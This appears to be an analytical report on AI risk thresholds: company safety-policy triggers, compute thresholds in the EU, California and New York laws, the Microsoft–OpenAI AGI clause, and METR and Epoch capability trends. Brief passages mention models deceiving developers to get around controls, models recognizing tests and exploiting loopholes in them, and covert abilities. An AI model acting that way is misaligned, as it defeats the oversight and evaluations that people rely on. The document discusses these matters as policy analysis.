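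The comparison is now more complicated. Suppose $r$ is the current rate of progress, $r_e$ is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and $r_f$ is the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI gave such help. The threshold then requires

$$r \ge 2\max(r_e, r_f).$$

AI therefore doesn't meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown, as it may have done at Google DeepMind, even if progress would have been half as fast without it. Anthropic made this explicit in July, reasoning that progress might just continue at the old pace. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

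The 2026 measurements were very close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic thought the threshold had probably not been crossed by mid-July.

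After METR published its wider assessment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's estimate of about 2 came with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, yet under a single threshold it determines whether a company takes on a new set of duties.

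On November 10, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

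It makes sense to let expectations count, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up, the research behind the new models is already over. But outsiders can't check the expectations in this case, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model, according to the Russian news report *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования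 ИИ* (RBC, 2026). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

Anthropic seems to have paused releases more by choice than because its policy required it. Its listed plans for this threshold don't include a pause, though it promises delays in certain situations that depend on its competitors and says it would consider them in others. The pause is evidence against the fear that a company with a flexible policy will never hold anything back. It is weaker evidence that the threshold worked, because Amodei might have chosen to pause anyway.

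### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has separate levels for each kind of danger. The first version, from December 2023, had four levels, from Low to Critical. A revision in April 2025 kept only High and Critical, and applied them to three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in a domain if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones.

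| Level | When OpenAI needs safeguards, under the 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| High | Before release |
| Critical | During development as well, with a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines "critical capability levels" for each domain, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. The September 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It sets separate levels for speeding up AI research and for fully automating a research team's work. The company also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

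Neither company has to give a model one overall level, so either can rate the same model as extremely dangerous in cybersecurity and unremarkable in biology. But a rating for one domain can still bundle different skills. Cybersecurity includes finding flaws, writing malware and staying hidden in a network, and a model may be much better at one of these than at the others.

Dividing capabilities into domains also helps only if the policy includes the right ones. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks among abilities that needed further study, without a formal threshold, and version 3.4 has no threshold for them either. In April 2026 the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking ability. It recognized the danger without a threshold, but its policy would not have required it to act if it had judged differently.

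OpenAI had a cyber threshold, and OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. Under the 2025 wording, development at that level must halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Both models are available to the public, but OpenAI could still have followed the rule by specifying those safeguards first, and the public versions do have cyber safeguards.

The Critical rating therefore didn't prevent the models' release, though it may have changed the conditions. Someone measuring its effect would want to know how long OpenAI delayed each model because of the rating, which functions it restricted, who could get fuller access, and how easily an attacker could get around the safeguards. AISI had switched the safeguards off for its cyber range test, so the result shows how much damage the models could do if the safeguards failed, not how easily an attacker could get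 around them.

### Triggers that depend less on one threshold

A company can keep the useful part of an if-then commitment, the duty to act, while relying less on a single measurement. The oldest method is a safety margin. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test its models for every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed for a sixfold margin between the tests and real danger. The margin covered the fourfold growth possible before the next test and left a factor of 1.5 for error.

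In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the margin, and it dropped the fixed number for that margin because the science of testing couldn't support one.

A margin in compute also gives less warning as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows by a factor of $G$ each year, a margin of $m$ lasts

$$T = \frac{\ln m}{\ln G}$$

years. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth, a sixfold margin lasts about six months. At double the rate of progress, it lasts three. A laboratory trial that takes longer than this can't provide a warning in time. It would be better to set the margin in months, by adding up how long it takes to test for the ability and to build the safeguard, then acting when a crossing looks likely within that period. This makes the policy depend on forecasts, which can be wrong, but a fixed margin also contains a forecast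 and merely hides it.

Companies could also use graduated thresholds, which add safeguards in small steps. Suppose a dangerous ability is scored from 0 to 100, and a company requires full safeguards at 60. If a model's true score is 65 but it gets 55 on the test, it has no extra safeguards. If the company instead adds a third of the safeguards at each of 20, 40 and 60, the same error leaves the model with two thirds of them. Each step also requires less of the company, so it has less reason to deny that it has reached one. Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards for automated research.

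Graduated thresholds have drawbacks too. There are more of them to define and test, and without one dramatic moment, it may be harder to rally outsiders. Some safeguards also can't be divided into useful parts. For example, partial protection for model weights may only change how a thief steals them.

Companies should also track both a model's strongest abilities and the minimum level it reaches across all tasks, since these matter for different dangers. A criminal needs only one ability that is strong enough, while an AI that replaces a whole research staff needs to be good at everything the staff does. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers both. Its condition on replacing the staff requires broad ability, but a model could meet its condition on accelerating progress through a few exceptional strengths. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to replacing its staff, yet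 the company has declared the acceleration condition met.

Regular reports can catch dangers that fall between thresholds. Anthropic now publishes one every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists its limitations, including the possibility that abilities change suddenly with scale. It also divides its case about misaligned AI into eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. A critic can therefore dispute one claim without arguing about a model's level. METR did something similar when it said that the public version of the report understated the acceleration of research.

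Anthropic must get an outside review when its models have crossed the research threshold and its public report omits important information, but the reviewers can't stop a release. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk relatively small, the board and an independent trust must also approve. This approval rule also has a trigger, but the trigger depends on the company's argument, which is much easier to identify than a model's exact level of ability.

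## Thresholds in laws and contracts

Legislators also need triggers that are easy to identify, and for advanced AI most have chosen the amount of computation used to train a model. Under a compute threshold, a developer takes on extra duties once training uses more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, regardless of what the model can do.

### How a compute threshold works

The number of operations is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times how long they run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach $10^{25}$ operations and about a year to reach $10^{26}$. (In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.)

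Legislators like to base thresholds on training computation mostly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. Cloud companies can also check the figure without learning how the model works. The threshold spares small firms because training on this scale is expensive. A developer who uses less computation to avoid the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

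| Rule | Line, in operations | What follows for the developer | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | The Commission |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government | The Secretary of Commerce |
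| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents within 15 days | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $10^{26}$ | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | The legislature |

The European threshold is a tenth of the main American ones. Heim and Koessler report that training computation had been growing about fourfold a year, so the difference amounts to about 20 months of growth at that rate.

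The EU threshold creates only a presumption. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is legally classified as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". Regulators presume that any model above $10^{25}$ operations has these capabilities. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company can contest this.

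The two state laws add a revenue test. Under California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer above the compute line counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's law was originally quite different, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the governor signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same compute and revenue thresholds and allows fines on large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

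### Dangerous models below the line

Training computation is a poor guide to danger when a model's abilities come from other sources, such as the computation it uses while answering. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that more computation at the time of use could make a model below a legal threshold as powerful as one above it. A model that can't make good use of extra thinking time soon stops improving, but companies have been getting better at training models to use it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including the use of more computation while answering. New York's law doesn't cover a company that only runs someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements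 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the exemption doesn't depend on how much computation the company uses.

Later training causes a similar problem. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that improvements after pre-training could raise a model's performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training computation, though fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total computation. A model pre-trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations could then perform like one trained with $4.5 \times 10^{26}$ or more, while its official count rose to just $9.1 \times 10^{25}$. The EU and both states count later training, but that helps only if developers use a lot of computation for it.

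Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can pass on much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no such rule. Under the EU's guidelines, the original model's computation counts toward whether a distilled model is classified as general-purpose.

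A specialized model can also be dangerous with very little training, so the 2023 US order (Federal Register, 2023) set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The state laws have no such threshold. They apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a model trained only on virus genomes would be exempt at any size.

Here is an invented example of two models whose risks are the reverse of what the line suggests.

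| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Translation and customer service | Finding security flaws in software |
| Origin | Trained from scratch | Distilled from a larger model, then trained on hacking exercises |
| Training operations | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Operations per task when used | $10^{13}$ | $10^{17}$ |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 100 | 5 | 60 |

Model A is above every threshold in the earlier table, so its developer has to publish documents and report incidents. Model B is below all the thresholds for general models. Although a criminal would prefer B, a small company that posted B's weights online would have no obligations under the California and New York laws.

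Regulators could try to count both kinds of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms, such as

$$S = \log_{10} C_{\text{training}} + w \log_{10} C_{\text{use}}.$$

Model A leads by 1.7 on the first term and B leads by 4 on the second before weighting, so B scores higher whenever $w$ is above about 0.42. But a developer can't know before release how much computation users will spend on each task, and one user may spend ten thousand times as much as another. The formula would also give a high score to a translation program that ran for a very long time on each task. Ord suggests a simpler repair, which is to keep the threshold at $10^{26}$ and add a lower one, perhaps $10^{24}$, that would cover Model B and other models trained to benefit from heavy computation at the time of use.

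The example is extreme. Among general-purpose models built at about the same time, those trained with more computation are usually more capable, which is why the measure has some use.

### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training computation is a crude measure of ability and an even cruder one of danger. They argue that it should serve as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination, and that the choice of safeguards should then depend on tests of the models themselves. Model A would be picked out by the filter, do badly on the hacking tests, and need no special protection against hackers. Because of the filter's mistake, its developer would have to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork.

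This is a good answer to the complaint that the line catches harmless models, but it doesn't help much with Model B, which never reaches the second step. Heim and Koessler expect other regulation to deal with some dangerous models below the line. A better solution is to let regulators designate such models individually. The European Commission can do this for a model below $10^{25}$ operations if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. Somebody still has to notice the model first. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission, but a small developer's model may already have spread across the internet by then.

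Officials may also need to move the compute threshold, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it are that cheaper chips bring more small companies over it and that experience may show that models just above it are harmless.

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. An early draft of California's law let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of this power among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The state's Department of Technology must instead recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, and legislators decide whether to adopt them. New York's new AI office can also recommend changes, and it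 may add reporting requirements itself.

The state laws make some use of capability thresholds. A large developer's published framework has to explain how the company defines and tests for dangerous levels of ability, and New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But a company can rewrite them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

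### The AGI clause

A compute threshold is easier to measure than AGI, which was the trigger in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI for almost seven years. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. This suited OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, since no investor would own it.

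The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which nearly matches the charter's standard of outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". That wording is clear enough for a mission statement, but in a contract it invites a lawsuit over the meaning of "most", because OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft would gain by denying it for as long as possible.

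A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced this judgement with a sum of money. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, though the companies could still have argued about what a system was "able" to earn. But profit also depends on prices, competition and the cost of chips, so a mediocre chatbot with a billion paying users could meet the threshold, while a system that proved famous theorems might earn very little.

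The amount due to investors could also grow for reasons unrelated to AI. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* describes a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft put its target return at $92 billion. The target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years. If the definition of AGI followed that target, the threshold for AGI would have risen every year even if OpenAI's systems stayed the same.

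In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel addressed the conflict of interest, but the definition of AGI was still vague. By November 2026 its members would have had to weigh a Millennium Prize proof against GPT-6 Astra's low score on the Remote Labor Index, and a great deal of money would have depended on their decision.

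In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. They dropped both two months later, before anyone had to apply them. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive.

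OpenAI and Microsoft also had commercial reasons to change their deal, apart from any judgment about AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would violate their contract. Under the new deal, OpenAI can use any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI 20% of its own sales of OpenAI models. Both companies also gained predictability, which is valuable at this scale. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*.

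Still, the companies could have kept the clause and changed everything else. After trying a verbal definition, a financial one and a panel, both preferred dates. That is fairly strong evidence that AGI is a bad trigger when a lot of money depends on it and the two sides want different answers.

The term "AGI" became easier for OpenAI to use once it had no legal consequences. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Five months earlier, a formal declaration would have started a review by the panel. The announcement did not oblige governments to act either. Constantin (2026) notes in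 *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US review before release was voluntary and that Europe had no such review.

### Triggers that need no stage

Dates are the easiest trigger to apply, because nobody can dispute whether one has passed. They work well for splitting revenue between two companies, but they don't depend on what AI can do. If OpenAI builds something in 2028 that its founders would have called AGI, Microsoft will still keep its license until 2032, which is what the original clause was meant to prevent.

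Revenue is almost as easy to check, and it directs the heaviest duties to companies that can afford them. But a company's revenue may have little to do with how dangerous its models are. A new company could raise billions of dollars from investors and train one of the world's most capable models without any revenue in the previous year. California would require it to report incidents but not to have a safety framework. New York's original test, at least $100 million spent on computation, would have covered that company. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue. California's legislators saw the gap and wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law.

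Incident reports are based on what has happened, so they can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, but they come only afterwards. The state definitions are also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 2026 break-ins during security tests would probably not have qualified. Requiring developers to report near misses, as airlines do, would provide much earlier warning.

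Regular audits don't need an accident or a crossed threshold to trigger them. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to have annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this along with the attorney general's power to update the definitions. Audits that measure a model's abilities are limited by the quality of the tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Auditors can still check, without measuring abilities, whether a company followed its own framework.

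A year is also a long time between audits. By Anthropic's estimate, effective compute is growing so fast that the models a company is training by the next audit may have little in common with the ones the auditor examined. California does require large developers to send the state a summary of their risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months. But the companies write these summaries themselves and can choose another reasonable schedule.

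## Forecasting with continuous measures of capability

Forecasters don't need the thresholds that laws, contracts and safety policies require. The simplest alternative to forecasting stages is to choose one continuous measure of ability, plot it for successive models and extend the trend.

An ordinary benchmark can't measure a long trend, because models eventually answer nearly all of its questions correctly. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so its successors can hardly improve on that score. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, forecasters also can't predict how the AI of 2035 will score on a benchmark hard enough to challenge it, because nobody has built one.

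Measuring a long trend in AI capability requires a scale that carries over from old tests to new ones. METR uses the time people take to complete a task. Epoch AI, a research group, links tests using the scores of models that have taken several of them.

### Measuring a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out METR's method:

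1. **Collect tasks.** The first set had 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The longest take up to 30 hours.
2. **Time people.** Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate it.
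3. **Run the models.** Each model tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
4. **Fit a curve.** For each model, the researchers fit a curve of success rate against the logarithm of task length, and read off the length at which it crosses 50%.
5. **Fit the trend.** They plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line.

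The curve in the fourth step is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the success rate is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

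A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The AI itself is usually several times faster than a person, and its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is a decent but far from perfect guide to how hard a task is for AI.

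Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon a great deal. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation, that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Success would then decay like a radioactive substance:

$$P = 2^{-t/h}.$$

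This is the $p^L$ formula for a task of many steps, with minutes in place of steps. Under this formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, a smaller drop than METR measured, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon could then manage only 52-second tasks at 99% reliability. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

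### From a trend line to a date

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. If the doubling time is $d$, the wait for a longer horizon is

$$T = d \cdot \log_2\frac{h_{\text{target}}}{h_{\text{now}}}.$$

A target of one month of human work, or 167 hours, is 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it requires 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, they take about 1,350 days, which puts the date at the end of 2028. This is earlier than the paper's central estimate of mid-2029 because o3 was already above the trend line. Kwa and colleagues added that if the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 continued, the date would probably be in 2027, or even late 2026.

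They trusted the slope more than any single horizon, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. It reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changes by as much as 10%. But if the human times were all off by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date in the example above by about eight months.

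Who is timed matters even more. When METR tried the method on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents' results fit the contractors' times. A "two-hour task" is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

### How the estimates have changed

METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the new trends. The latest estimate in the table comes from METR's November update, as described in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

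| Published | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

Some of the acceleration came from the change in tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 days on the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the line between them steeper, even though the models hadn't changed.

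Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give another reason to be careful with short stretches of the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they drop the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and find that it barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A model improving at a constant pace would seem to progress quickly over the first range and then slow down.

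The larger problem is a shortage of long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed timed runs on only five. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February, solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks had become too easy, as AISI's cyber tasks had, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

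A sparse test is also easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had very few tasks lasting two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could have lengthened its model's measured horizon by training it on such contests.

METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

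### One horizon for many kinds of work

In July 2025 METR compared horizons across nine benchmarks. The best models had horizons of about an hour or more on software, contest mathematics and science questions, but only about two minutes on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen. Most horizons were growing at similar rates, though the one for Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

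Abilities that grow at similar rates can still reach the same level years apart. If one horizon is 60 times shorter than another and both double every four months, the shorter one stays 5.9 doublings, or about two years, behind. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A single horizon may therefore be fairly accurate about the pace of progress in many fields but badly wrong about the level of ability in each.

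Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern within software. They scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved about as quickly on both.

The November update tested judgment more directly, on two tasks that matter for automated research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

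Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the famous AI charts mislead because real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google.

Lack of ability can't explain all of that large gap. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees gave the models may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80% success at any length. He also had to estimate the benchmark horizons from another index, because METR hadn't measured those models. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, it amounts to only five doublings, or 18 months at the latest pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly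 between June and October than the charts implied, which is more worrying for trend forecasters. Four months is a short period to judge by, but if the slower growth continues, the forecast trend's slope is wrong as well as its level.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale without timing any people. It relies on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which says how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

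$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Epoch AI fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to best reproduce all the known scores. METR's curve has almost the same form, but METR sets each task's difficulty from how long people take to complete it, while Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores. *BRIDGE* (2026) combines the two methods by inferring difficulty from model results and then converting it to human time, which could save researchers from timing people on every new benchmark.

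Here is an invented example with three models and two benchmarks, an old one of difficulty 120 and a new one of difficulty 160, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | Not tested | 130 |
| Y | 95% | 27% | 150 |
| Z | Not tested | 73% | 170 |

On the old benchmark, X scored 73% and Y scored 95%, a difference of about 20 points of ability. On the new one, Y scored 27% and Z scored 73%, which is also a difference of about 20 points. Because Y took both tests, we can estimate that Z is about 40 points above X, even though X and Z never took the same test. Z would have scored about 99% on the old benchmark, where a few faulty questions could have hidden most of its lead over Y.

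The method determines only relative distances, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores can still change as results come in. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed them at 169 and 166.

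The index can be used to express a lead in months, which is easier to understand than a lead in points. On a cybersecurity version of the index, the best model with downloadable weights scored 160 in October, 11 points behind the leaders. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so the downloadable model was six to seven months behind.

It is also less vulnerable to an objection in Lewis's *General capability* (2026). Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability is an interval scale, on which every one-unit step is the same amount of improvement, as every degree on a thermometer is the same change in temperature. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Lewis notes that for a task like making scientific breakthroughs, going from no success to occasional success may matter more than all the later gains together.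 Whether AI is "accelerating" can then depend on the chart, since a steady doubling of the time horizon is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a curve that keeps getting steeper on a linear one.

But stretching the axis doesn't change the date on which a model first passes a given level. A forecaster can avoid much of the problem by predicting dates and stating errors in months.

### How well extrapolation has worked

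Few forecasts have been resolved, which Sarma and colleagues list as one of the field's main weaknesses. But the 2025 time-horizon trend can now be roughly tested. The table starts from o3's horizon of 121 minutes on METR's January 2026 tasks and shows the predicted horizon of the best model 17 months later, in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, had a measured horizon of about 40 hours.

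| Method | Predicted horizon | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 2 hours | 20 |
| Same number of minutes added each year as in 2019–25 | 2.5 hours | 16 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 11 hours | 3.5 |
| Doubling every 5 months | 21 hours | 1.9 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 38 hours | 1.05 |
| Doubling every 3 months | 102 hours | 0.4 |

The long-run trend easily beat both simple baselines but was still about a year late. The faster trend did better. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original report suggested a doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only about six models. A four-month doubling time, the middle of that range, was almost exactly right, but the predictions from three and five months differ by a factor of five. The close match is partly luck, since METR changed its tasks in the meantime and the 40 hours is a round figure.

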